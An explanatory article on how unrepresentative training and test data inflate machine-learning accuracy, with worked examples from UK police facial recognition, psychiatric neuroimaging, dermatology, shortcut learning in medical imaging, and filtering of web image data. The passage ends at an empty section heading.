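# High accuracy from unrepresentative training data: why it happens in critical AI systems, and how to detect and reduce the bias

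## What accuracy and representativeness measure

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. They are unrepresentative when they contain different kinds of cases, or different proportions of them, from those the model will be used on. A model trained on unrepresentative data can still score very well in testing, often because the test data are skewed in the same way or because the score is an average that hides poor results for one group. The consequences are most serious where the model's output helps decide who receives treatment, who gets a job or whom the police visit.

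British police have used one facial recognition system to compare a photograph of an unknown person, typically a still from CCTV or a phone, with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran the tests and published the full results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It first ran 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were among some 180,000 in a reference database, and the software ranked the right person first in 3,510. It then ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so any match was false. With the software set to report matches scoring above 0.8, a false match appeared in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate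 was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

The laboratory tested a finished product and did not examine its training data, so the cause of the gap is still unknown. The product was also old. Its vendor told the trade publication Biometric Update that later versions had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*), and the Home Office has bought a replacement. But *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that group differences persist in the latest tests by NIST, the US standards agency.

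Such a system is critical because its errors fall on people who often cannot see or contest them. A false match puts someone in the custody database at risk, and that person may have been nowhere near the crime and may never learn of the search. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO, the data regulator, its deputy commissioner complained that nobody had told the office about the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

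Police rules require a trained operator and an investigating officer to check every match. But inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that police commissioners knew of no one harmed by the bias in the British system, though they attributed this more to luck than to design. In the United States, a Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail after a false match, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

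### Training, testing and use

A developer usually trains the model on most of a single collection of data and measures its performance on the rest, called the test set. The target population is the people or cases the system will be used on.

An internal test takes its examples from the same source as the training data. For example, a hospital might train a model on its own X-rays and test it on other X-rays from its archive. Cross-validation is also an internal test. The developer splits the data into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for testing once. An external test uses data from a different place, time or population, such as X-rays from another hospital.

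Internal tests can detect overfitting, in which a model has in effect memorised its training examples, but not a pattern that holds throughout the collection and nowhere else. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that developers call the result of such a test "generalization error", a term that overstates what the test measures.

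An external test can also differ from the conditions in which a system is used. The subjects in the British face-search test were actors, extras and police cadets, photographed in focus and at good resolution, whereas police submit doorbell footage and social media pictures. The test database was about a hundredth the size of the real one, and a larger database creates more chances of a false match at the same setting.

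### Measures of performance

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a prevalence of 10%. A model flags 80 of these patients and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the model classifies correctly | (80 + 810) / 1,000 = 89% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of true cases that the model catches | 80 / 100 = 80% |
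| Specificity | Share of non-cases that the model correctly clears | 810 / 900 = 90% |
| AUROC | Probability that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case | At 0.90, the ill patient ranks higher in 90 of 100 such pairs |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 200 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 are ill |

Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity all depend on the decision threshold, the score above which the system acts. In the face-search tests, a threshold of 0.9 produced no false matches, but sensitivity was 91.9%. At 0.8, sensitivity rose to 99.0% and 2.7% of searches produced false matches; at 0.7, the figures were 99.8% and 32.6%. The Home Office does not state the threshold that police used, but it reports a sensitivity of over 99% at that setting, which suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. Wilding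 and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had lobbied for that kind of setting because a more accurate one yielded fewer potential suspects.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold and doesn't measure calibration. Halving every probability predicted by a well-calibrated model would make the predictions too low but leave the AUROC unchanged.

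Choosing among these measures is partly a judgement about which errors matter. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (Keeling, 2023) uses disease screening as an example. Someone who would rather alarm a healthy patient than miss an ill one will give recall more weight than precision, the share of flagged patients who are really ill (80 of 170, or 47%, in the example above). Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad will weight recall and precision equally. The two can look at the same results and disagree about whether the model is biased against a group.

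### The overall figure as a weighted mean

Overall accuracy is the sum, over all groups in the test set, of each group's share multiplied by the accuracy within that group. With shares w and group accuracies a, for k groups:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ, where the shares add up to 1.

The model determines each group's accuracy, and whoever assembles the test set determines each group's share of it. Overall sensitivity is likewise a weighted average of the groups' sensitivities, with each group weighted by its share of the true cases. For specificity, the weights are the groups' shares of the non-cases. Overall AUROC is not a weighted average of the groups' AUROCs, because it also counts pairs in which the case belongs to one group and the non-case to another.

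The table shows how much the overall false-match rate in face searches changes when only the six groups' shares of the searches change. Both calculations use the false-match rates that the laboratory measured at a threshold of 0.7. One gives the groups equal shares, and the other uses shares based on police arrest figures.

| Group | False-match rate | Contribution with equal shares | Share of arrests | Contribution with arrest shares |
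|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian female | 48.0% | 8.0 | 0.7% | 0.3 |
| Asian male | 38.6% | 6.4 | 7.2% | 2.8 |
| Black female | 71.6% | 11.9 | 1.0% | 0.7 |
| Black male | 26.8% | 4.5 | 8.6% | 2.3 |
| White female | 14.9% | 2.5 | 13.3% | 2.0 |
| White male | 8.4% | 1.4 | 69.2% | 5.8 |
| Overall | | 34.7% | | 13.9% |

The National Physical Laboratory reweighted the individual searches and got slightly lower totals: 0.34 with equal shares, 0.13 with arrest shares, and 0.15 with the ethnic mix of the census. The software, the threshold and the 71.6% rate for Black women are the same throughout. But Black women's searches account for about a third of the total with equal shares and about a twentieth with arrest shares, and a buyer who saw only the lower total could not tell what the rate for Black women was.

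### Two senses of "representative"

If a result depends on who is in the sample, it is natural to want a representative sample. In machine learning, "representative" has two main senses. It can mean that the sample is a miniature, with the same proportions as the population, or that it has coverage, with examples of every relevant kind of case in any proportions.

*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) gives measures for both miniatures and coverage. One measure of a miniature is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the sample and the population. One measure of coverage is Shannon entropy, −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of the sample in group i. Suppose a population is 90% group A and 10% group B. A sample with the same split has a gap of 0 and an entropy of 0.33. A sample split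 evenly has a gap of 0.4 and an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible with two groups. Between these two splits, increasing group B's share improves coverage but makes the sample a less accurate miniature.

A sample that matches the census gives the better estimate of overall performance if searches follow the same mix. But it would have included only about 16 Black people among the laboratory's 401 subjects, instead of the 111 the laboratory recruited, and 16 is far too few to measure a false-match rate of a few per cent.

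Training data pose a similar problem. Keeling gives the example of HbA1c, a blood-sugar measure more strongly associated with stroke in women over 55 than in younger women. A model trained on data from few older women may apply the younger women's pattern to all women. Coverage also extends only to the kinds of case that somebody thought to list. For example, the laboratory published no separate error rates for its 24 subjects of mixed or other ethnicity.

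Statisticians were arguing about the word "representative" long before anyone applied it to AI, as Chasalow and Levy recount. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed that an "approximate miniature" of a population could stand in for a full count, and some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. Statisticians later disagreed about how to choose the sample. Some favoured random selection, while others deliberately matched the sample to the population on known traits such as occupation. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman helped settle the dispute in favour of random selection, and he used "representative" to describe the method instead of the sample. Under his definition, a sample may have the wrong proportions as long as the statistician knows each person's chance of selection and can weight the answers accordingly. Importance weights, which make some training or test examples count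 more than others, follow the same logic.

In politics, people disagree about whether representatives need to resemble those they represent. Hanna Pitkin, in a 1967 study of political representation, identified representativeness with standing for others by resembling them. Rival accounts are based on authorisation, accountability or expertise, none of which requires resemblance. In the 1930s, the pollster George Gallup drew on both the scientific and democratic associations of representativeness when he promoted his surveys as a voice for the common man. His early polls undersampled African Americans, immigrants, women and people on low incomes, partly because they did not fit the pollsters' picture of a likely voter.

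AI researchers still use "representative" loosely. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. They found that 66 aimed for coverage, 15 aimed for a miniature of the population, and 10 claimed representativeness without justification. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word usually needs a stated population and a stated respect in which the sample resembles it.

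### Kinds of distribution shift

A sample that matches its population when it is collected can fail to match it a year later or in another city. Distribution shift is a difference in distribution between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The standard theory of supervised learning assumes there is no shift, which the statistician David Hand thought "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". For inputs x and label y, the joint distribution factors as P(x)P(y | x) or as P(y)P(x | y), and the common kinds of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

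When the mix of inputs shifts, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, a skin-lesion model trained mostly on images of light-skinned patients might be used in a clinic where most patients have dark skin. The correct diagnosis for any given image stays the same, but many more of the images are of a kind that was rare in the training data.

In a shift in prevalence, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, ill patients may become rarer but look the same as before. Suppose the disease model described earlier moves from a clinic where 10% of patients are ill to a screening programme where 1% are, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 1,000 people, it now flags 8 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are healthy. Accuracy rises from 89.0% to 89.9%, but the share of flagged people who are ill falls from 47% to 7%. If the model gives probabilities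 that were accurate for the clinic, they will be too high for the programme.

The relation between input and label, P(y | x), can also change, so that the same facts about a person predict a different outcome. Chasalow and Levy describe a case from the 1880s, when American life insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit. The insurers cited mortality figures from sources that included the 1870 census, and argued that the difference was permanent. Campaigners replied that death rates recorded so soon after slavery need not hold for people living in freedom. They added that equal treatment was a matter of right even if the rates did hold, an objection that better data could not answer. Settling the factual question required new records, because the old ones did not contain the later death rates and reweighting could not supply them.

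## Why skewed, uniform or small samples give high accuracy

Suppose a developer's training and test data are 95% group A and 5% group B, while the target population is 60% group A and 40% group B. The developer trains model 1 on the original training data and model 2 on a more balanced set, then compares them on the test set.

| | Accuracy on group A | Accuracy on group B | Test set (95% A, 5% B) | Target population (60% A, 40% B) |
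|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 96% | 70% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Model 2 | 93% | 88% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Model 1's accuracy is almost two percentage points higher than model 2's on the test set, but it would be over five points lower in the target population. Of 2,000 people in the test set, 100 belong to group B. Model 2 makes 18 fewer errors than model 1 on those 100 people and 57 more on the 1,900 in group A. Of 2,000 people from the target population, 800 belong to group B, so model 2 would make 144 fewer errors on group B and 36 more on group A.

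The two models are equally accurate when group B makes up one seventh of the sample, or about 14%. If its share is any smaller, the developer would choose model 1. A larger test set from the same source would only measure the 94.7% more precisely, and cross-validation would not help because the whole collection has the same 95:5 mix. Developers also use such scores for smaller decisions, such as which features to keep and when to stop training, and each of these can favour group A. Training can favour group A too, because most learning algorithms minimise the average error over the training examples, and only one example in twenty comes from group B.

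### Uniform samples

Leaving whole kinds of case out of a data set can make the task easier, because the remaining cases are more alike. In *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, Schnack and Kahn (2016) worked out how large this effect could be, to explain why models that detect schizophrenia from brain scans had scored better in small studies than in large ones.

Such a model turns each scan into a score. Suppose that patients' scores and healthy people's scores both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the two means are a distance Δ apart. The effect size is d = Δ/σ. A threshold halfway between the means is d/2 standard deviations from each, so the share of people on the correct side of it is

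accuracy = Φ(d/2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 90% requires d = 2.56. Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.8 large, but it gives an accuracy of only 66%.

Suppose there are two kinds of patient, such as people who have just fallen ill and people who have been ill for decades. The illness affects some brain features in both kinds and others in only one. A linear model trained only on the first kind learns nothing about features that matter only in the second. Let f be the fraction of useful features that the two kinds share. When researchers test the model on the second kind, only the shared features help, and the effect size falls from d to f × d. With f = 0.5, it falls from 2.56 to 1.28, and accuracy falls from 90% to 74%.

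The researchers could instead train on an equal mixture of both kinds of patient. The mixed model is an average of the models they would get from each kind alone, so it fits neither kind perfectly. Schnack and Kahn show that f is also the cosine of the angle between those two models, if each is drawn as an arrow whose coordinates are its feature weights. With f = 0.5, the angle is 60° and the mixed model lies midway, 30° from each. Mixing multiplies the effect size by the cosine of half the angle, √((1 + f)/2), which is 0.87 here. The effect size falls to 2.22, which gives an accuracy of 87% on both kinds of patient.

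| Shared fraction f | Uniform model, own kind | Uniform model, other kind | Uniform model, average over both | Mixed model, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 74% | 82% | 87% |
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 82% |
| −0.5 | 90% | 26% | 58% | 74% |

With f = 0.5, an internal test would show 90% for the uniform model and 87% for the mixed one, but the uniform model is the better choice only where about four fifths or more of the patients are of the kind in its training data. The value of f can be negative when the same feature is linked to the illness in opposite directions, for example if a patch of cortex is unusually thin in some patients with the illness and unusually thick in others.

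The calculation assumes a linear model, normal scores with equal spread, and a threshold that stays halfway between the means. It also assumes that each kind of patient is equally easy to detect on its own, and that the samples are large enough that chance variation is negligible. Recruiting people of more varied ages, or using several scanners, also reduces accuracy by widening the spread of scores, even if the illness looks the same in everyone. Doubling the spread halves d, which reduces accuracy as much as a shared fraction of 0.5 does.

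Among the schizophrenia studies that Schnack and Kahn collected, the best small ones reached 90% accuracy or more. The highest accuracy fell steadily as samples grew beyond about 50 people per group, and was below 70% in studies with more than 150 per group. Few of the researchers had tested their model on a separate sample. When they did, accuracy rose in two small studies, probably by luck, and fell by more than ten points in two others. It fell by one point in the only large study tested this way, by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues.

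The study by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues also shows that a feature can be useful in only one sample. Half of the patients in their training sample took an older type of antipsychotic, which affects a brain region called the striatum. When the researchers removed the striatum from the model, accuracy fell by four points in the training sample but did not fall in the second sample, where only 8% of patients took those drugs. When they kept only the 10% of features with the largest weights, accuracy rose to 86.8% in the training sample but stayed at about 69% in the second.

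Uniformity may not explain the whole decline. If a sample contains H equally common kinds of patient, and each shares a fraction f of its useful features with every other, the same geometry multiplies d by √((1 + (H − 1)f)/H). This factor never falls below √f. Schnack and Kahn estimated f at about 0.6 between the training and test samples of the smaller studies. At that value, an accuracy of 90% would level off at about 84%, however varied the sample became. Schnack and Kahn's curve, which they drew to describe the trend without formally fitting it to the data, falls much further because it assumes that different kinds of patient share no useful features.

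### Chance and selective reporting

Chance affects measured accuracy more when the test sample is small. If a model's true accuracy is p and researchers test it on N people, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/N). A model that is right 80% of the time will score between about 69% and 91% in 95 of 100 tests on 50 people. With 200 people, the range narrows to between 74% and 86%.

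*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect with brain scans from a 2018 competition. The 49 teams had tried to distinguish people with depression from healthy people and reached only 60–65% accuracy on a large test set, whereas many small studies had reported 80% or more. Flint and colleagues trained a simple model on 1,254 people, and its accuracy was 61%. When they tested this model on random sets of 20 people, its scores ranged from 35% to 95%, and about three in ten were 70% or higher. The standard deviation of the scores was 10 points with sets of 20 people and 4 points with sets of 100. Small training sets did not produce such high scores. Models trained on 20 people and tested on 300 never scored above 69%.

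The researchers saw the same pattern with a dummy classifier, which guesses without using the scans. Its true accuracy is 50%, but it will classify at least 14 of 20 people correctly about 6% of the time. With 100 people, its chance of getting at least 70 right is about 1 in 25,000.

Luck lowers scores as often as it raises them, so it makes small studies look better on average only if high scores are more likely to be published. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 61%, and researchers repeatedly test it on groups of 20 people but publish only results of 70% or more. They would publish 28% of their results, and the average published accuracy would be 74%.

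Selection can also happen within a single study. In *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis*, Vieira, Gong and colleagues (2019) applied four algorithms to three sets of brain measurements at each of five sites. The 60 accuracies ranged from 41% to 70.5%. Only two were above 70%, and the researchers note that reporting only those two would have been misleading. They also checked earlier work on schizophrenia and psychosis for selective publication, and found that a plot of the published studies by size and effect was skewed towards large effects.

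### Features chosen with the test data in view

Small samples also magnify a common mistake in testing. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autistic people, half of which had 80 participants or fewer. Smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70, which statistically accounts for 49% of the variation in accuracy.

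To look for a cause, the researchers generated 50 features of random numbers for two equal groups, so that no model could truly do better than 50%. They chose the 10 most useful features and tuned the model on the whole dataset before running cross-validation. The measured accuracy was well above 50%, especially in small samples, and some inflation remained even with 1,000 cases. Among 50 random features, a few will differ between the groups by chance. Because the researchers included the test cases when choosing features, the chance differences they picked up were also present in the test cases. Nested cross-validation, which chooses features and settings again for each split using only the training portion, removed the inflation.

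Vabalas and colleagues also generated data with a real difference between the groups. With proper testing, accuracy levelled off at about 77% once the sample reached 700. The faulty procedure often produced a perfect score on samples of fewer than 60.

Recent reviews still report high accuracy from small samples. *Structural and Functional Neuroimaging Biomarkers as Predictors of Psychosis Conversion*, from January 2026, lists accuracies of 80–91% from studies of 19 to 274 people at high risk of psychosis. Only one of those studies tested its model on an independent group. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds*, a meta-analysis from June 2026, studies with 1,000 participants or fewer had higher sensitivity and fewer false positives than larger ones.

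### Weighing the explanations

Flint and colleagues argue that uniformity cannot explain their results. They drew their small samples at random from one pool, so these had no stricter entry criteria than the large ones, and their dummy classifier ignored the participants. The results show that chance alone can produce very high scores in small tests. They do not rule out an effect of uniformity in real studies, because random sampling removes the selective recruitment that Schnack and Kahn described.

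A score that was high by luck should fall when researchers test the model on new people from the same hospital, whereas one that was high because the patients were alike should hold up there and fall at other hospitals. Vieira and colleagues' two best models were about 70% accurate in nested cross-validation at their own sites, but only 49–61% accurate at the other four. One of them labelled nearly everyone at another site a patient, with a sensitivity of 96.5% and a specificity of 8.4%. With over 200 people at each home site, sampling error is only about three points, so bad luck in the new tests is unlikely to explain losses of 9 to 21 points. But these were the best 2 of 60 results, so their original scores were probably somewhat lucky.

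Benkarim, Paquola and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging*, varying the diversity of the participants while keeping their number the same. They worked with two collections of scans from autistic and non-autistic people. They used age, sex and scanning site to place each participant on a single scale, divided the scale into ten equal parts, and trained models on every possible combination of five parts. Diversity substantially affected accuracy in new participants, even after they matched the two groups and adjusted the scans for the same three traits. Their scale leaves out differences in the illness itself, such as duration or severity, which are central to Schnack and Kahn's account.

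Comparisons between diseases give weaker support for uniformity as the explanation. Schnack and Kahn note that accuracy stayed high in large studies of Alzheimer's disease but fell in those of mild cognitive impairment, a looser diagnosis. Selective reporting should affect research on both conditions, but luck could still produce a similar contrast, because when a model's true accuracy is higher, its measured accuracy varies less by chance and has less room to exceed the true value.

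Chance and selective reporting are enough to explain the most extreme scores from tests on a few dozen people. Differences between patients and sites are a better explanation when a model tested on hundreds of people fails elsewhere.

The largest recent body of evidence comes from research on Parkinson's disease. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies that used voice recordings, handwriting, brain scans and other data. The median accuracy was 95.3%, but only 20 studies had tested a model on an independent group or dataset. Ten of those gave internal and external figures that could be compared. Performance was lower on the external data in eight and higher in two. The largest fall in accuracy was 29 points, for a brain-scan model. A voice model's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on another set of recordings.

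Accuracy in the Parkinson's studies was only slightly lower in larger samples. The Spearman rank correlation between sample size and accuracy was −0.22 over 209 results. It was −0.38 in studies that relied on internal cross-validation and −0.01 in those that set aside a single test set. Luck and selective reporting do not easily explain this difference, because luck should matter at least as much with a single test set, which contains only a fraction of the participants. Faulty cross-validation of the kind that Vabalas and colleagues simulated explains it better.

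Pinto Neto and Pinho are cautious about any such conclusion. Their correlation compares whole studies, which also differed in their data, methods and difficulty. For brain scans, the correlation was positive (+0.18) instead of negative, and a statistical model that included sample size and several other study traits explained just 13% of the variation in accuracy. They also think ten external comparisons are too few to estimate how much performance a model typically loses, especially since the researchers who published both internal and external results may not be typical.

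### Prevalence and easy cases

The people who assemble a test set also decide how many ill and healthy cases to include. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Ivanovic, Popa and colleagues, 2026) reports that melanoma typically accounts for 2–5% of the skin lesions that dermatologists assess, but 30–50% of those in most test sets for image classifiers. The table shows how this difference affects the results of a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

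| Per 1,000 lesions | Test set, 40% melanoma | Clinic, 3% melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | 400 | 30 |
| Melanomas flagged | 360 | 27 |
| Harmless lesions flagged | 60 | 97 |
| Share of flagged lesions that are melanoma | 86% | 22% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

As in the earlier screening example, accuracy does not show that positive results have become less reliable. A model that classified every lesion as harmless would be 97% accurate in the clinic.

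The same arithmetic applies to the British face searches, which had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a false-match rate of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.8. If half of all searches were for people in the database, as was roughly true of the laboratory's test, about 97% of matches would be correct. If only a tenth of searches were for people in the database, 80% of matches would be correct.

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that a model catches, so at a fixed threshold it does not depend on how many harmless lesions are in the test set. Ivanovic and colleagues write that the high share of melanomas in test sets inflates sensitivity, but prevalence alone cannot do that. Sensitivity rises if the melanomas in the test set are easier to recognise than those in the clinic. For example, a model that catches 98% of advanced melanomas and 75% of early ones would have a sensitivity of 93% in a test set where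 80% of the melanomas are advanced, and 82% in a clinic where 30% are. Specificity rises in the same way if the test set leaves out harmless lesions that look like melanoma.

Anyone who knows a model's sensitivity and specificity can recalculate how likely a positive result is to be correct at a new prevalence, but cannot calculate how the model would perform on difficult cases missing from the test set. Ivanovic and colleagues describe a study by Mitre and colleagues of lesions on the hands and feet, which are rare in the usual training images. At a threshold that caught 95% of melanomas, AI correctly cleared between 0% and 4.3% of the harmless lesions in Black patients.

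Studies that compare diagnosed patients with healthy volunteers often leave out the difficult cases by design. The healthy participants in the depression competition had no current or past psychiatric disorder, whereas a psychiatrist usually has to choose between several possible diagnoses. Almost all of the 264 Parkinson's studies compared patients who already had a diagnosis with people who did not have the disease. Their median accuracy of 95.3% is therefore no evidence that the models can detect Parkinson's before a doctor does.

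## Why shortcuts, filtered data and biased labels give high scores

A model can also score well because of how a hospital made its images, which examples a developer discarded, or how someone labeled the data. As with a skewed sample, a larger internal test will not reveal the problem.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to leave their beds and a fixed machine for everyone else. A developer collects images of 500 people with pneumonia and 500 healthy people. The portable machine took 90% of the pneumonia images and 10% of the healthy ones. A shadow on the lung appears in 80% of people with pneumonia, and a similar shadow appears in 20% of healthy people, whichever machine took the image.

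| Machine | Shadow | First hospital: ill | First hospital: healthy | Most accurate answer there | Second hospital: ill | Second hospital: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | Yes | 360 | 10 | Ill | 200 | 50 |
| Portable | No | 90 | 40 | Ill | 50 | 200 |
| Fixed | Yes | 40 | 90 | Healthy | 200 | 50 |
| Fixed | No | 10 | 360 | Healthy | 50 | 200 |

The most accurate rule for the first hospital predicts the more common label for each combination of machine type and shadow. In effect, it ignores the shadow. For example, it labels people as ill even when their portable image shows no shadow, because 90 of those 130 people are ill. The rule is right for 900 of the 1,000 people, while a rule that used only the shadow would be right for 800. A developer who compared the two on an internal test would choose the rule based on the machine.

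At the second hospital, staff use each machine for half of the ill people and half of the healthy ones. The shadow still predicts the diagnosis correctly 80% of the time, but the machine does so only 50% of the time, no better than chance. The model misses 250 of the 500 people with pneumonia, including 200 whose images show a shadow.

Small differences in contrast or brightness can reveal which machine took an image, even if the model isn't given that information. If the developer takes all the ill people from one source and all the healthy people from another, a model could score 100% by recognising the source, without learning anything about the disease.

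In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024), Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues looked for shortcuts in 13 datasets covering 207,487 patients. For each task, they trained one model in the usual way and another on scrambled versions of the same data. Scrambling an X-ray moves its pixels to random positions, so no doctor could read it, but keeps the same number of dark and bright pixels. The researchers also scrambled CT scans, heart traces, lung sounds and the words and letters of discharge summaries. If the scrambled data contained nothing useful, the second model's AUROC would be about 0.5.

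They treated anything above 0.5 as the contribution of shortcuts and subtracted it from the internal result:

estimated external AUROC = internal AUROC − (scrambled AUROC − 0.5).

They then compared the estimate with the model's actual performance on data from elsewhere. The table gives some of their results. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Task | Internal test | Scrambled data | Estimate | External test |
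|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, chest X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Abnormal lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Interstitial lung disease, CT scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart disorders, heart traces | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Five chest conditions, X-rays from Boston, tested on Stanford's | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| The same, trained on Stanford's and tested on Boston's | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
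| Readmission to hospital, discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Average over all datasets | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Internal performance was higher on tasks where the scrambled data were more informative (rank correlation 0.80). The models trained on scrambled data had an average AUROC of only 0.52 on scrambled data from elsewhere, so the patterns they had found were almost useless outside the original collection.

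Such a pattern can arise in ordinary care, as with the lung-disease scans. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that doctors who suspect interstitial lung disease may order a scan with settings chosen to confirm it, while other patients get a general-purpose scan, so the settings predict the diagnosis. The external scans came from the same Toronto hospital network, but from a department that used different scanners to plan radiotherapy for lung cancer.

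The method is only a rough guide for any single model. In 8 of 11 comparisons, its estimate was closer to the external result than the internal score was, but for heart traces it was 0.18 too low. Some of the information left after scrambling may be medically relevant. For example, obesity is a risk factor for an enlarged heart and also changes the brightness of an X-ray. Scores can also fall for reasons other than shortcuts. In the external COVID-19 test, the people without the disease were patients who had tested negative for it. Some probably had other lung problems, so this test may have included more of the difficult cases.

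Adding training data from a second hospital did not reliably solve the problem. A model trained on X-rays from Boston had an AUROC of 0.73 on X-rays from Stanford. When the researchers added X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health to the training data, the AUROC fell to 0.69. They think a model can learn to recognise each hospital and then apply that hospital's shortcut. Training on data from more sources may make this harder. The researchers cite a COVID-19 model trained on data from 20 hospitals, which had an AUROC above 0.92 and performed well at independent sites.

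### Hospital signatures in newer models

Researchers have since found that pathology foundation models pick up differences in how hospital laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue. These large models are trained on millions of microscope images of tissue, and other developers adapt them to particular tasks. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 of them on about 100,000 small images from 34 medical centres. The researchers could identify the hospital with 88–98% accuracy from the features that the models extracted, according to BIFOLD, one of the Berlin institutes behind the study. In one case, a model adapted to detect cancer labelled a clearly malignant image as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. The people in the example above whose shadow is visible on a fixed-machine image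 are misdiagnosed for the same reason.

A model can contain information about the hospital without using it to make a diagnosis. The risk that it will use this information arises when the hospital and the diagnosis are linked in the examples developers use to adapt the model. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that hospital information can affect the diagnosis. In tests of ten foundation models, mistakes about the type of cancer were traceable to images of other cancer types from the same centre.

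Training on more data appears to reduce the problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data among the 20 models. However, some performance was still lost between centres even after the researchers standardised the stain colours and statistically corrected the features. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a 2026 study of soft-tissue tumours, reports that several foundation models coped well with changes of stain and scanner, particularly if their developers had included a few slides with varied stains in the training data. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Zhang (2026) removed much of the hospital information from a model's features and found that disease classification stayed as good or improved, which suggests that the models did not need that information.

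### Filtered data

Developers of large image models filter their training data from billions of examples on the web, and they often judge a filter by whether it raises scores on standard benchmarks. If a benchmark contains mostly Western photographs, developers will tend to choose filters that keep Western examples.

Vision–language models learn to match photographs with their captions. They can then classify a new photograph by finding the category name that fits it best. The usual benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Most of the photographs come from a few Western countries. Many developers have trained these models only on images with English captions.

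Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this filter in *No Filter*. At Google DeepMind, they trained models with the same design and the same amount of computing power on 10 billion image–caption pairs each. Some models received only pairs with English captions. Others received pairs from all over the world, with non-English captions machine-translated into English.

| Test | English only | Global, translated | Difference |
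|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% | −2.1 |
| Finding the caption for a photograph (COCO, another Western benchmark) | 59.3% | 54.0% | −5.3 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% | +5.6 |
| Household objects in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 50.0% | +1.4 |
| Common objects in six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.8% | +1.0 |

A developer who looked only at the first two rows would keep the filter. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada, but such mistakes have little effect on the score when a benchmark has few photographs from Iran.

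The Dollar Street photographs also record each household's monthly income. The English-only model recognised 62.4% of objects in the richest group of homes and 29.9% in the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. With the global data, the gap was 27.4 points. So the filter widened the gap, but about five sixths of it remained without the filter.

### More data and better filters

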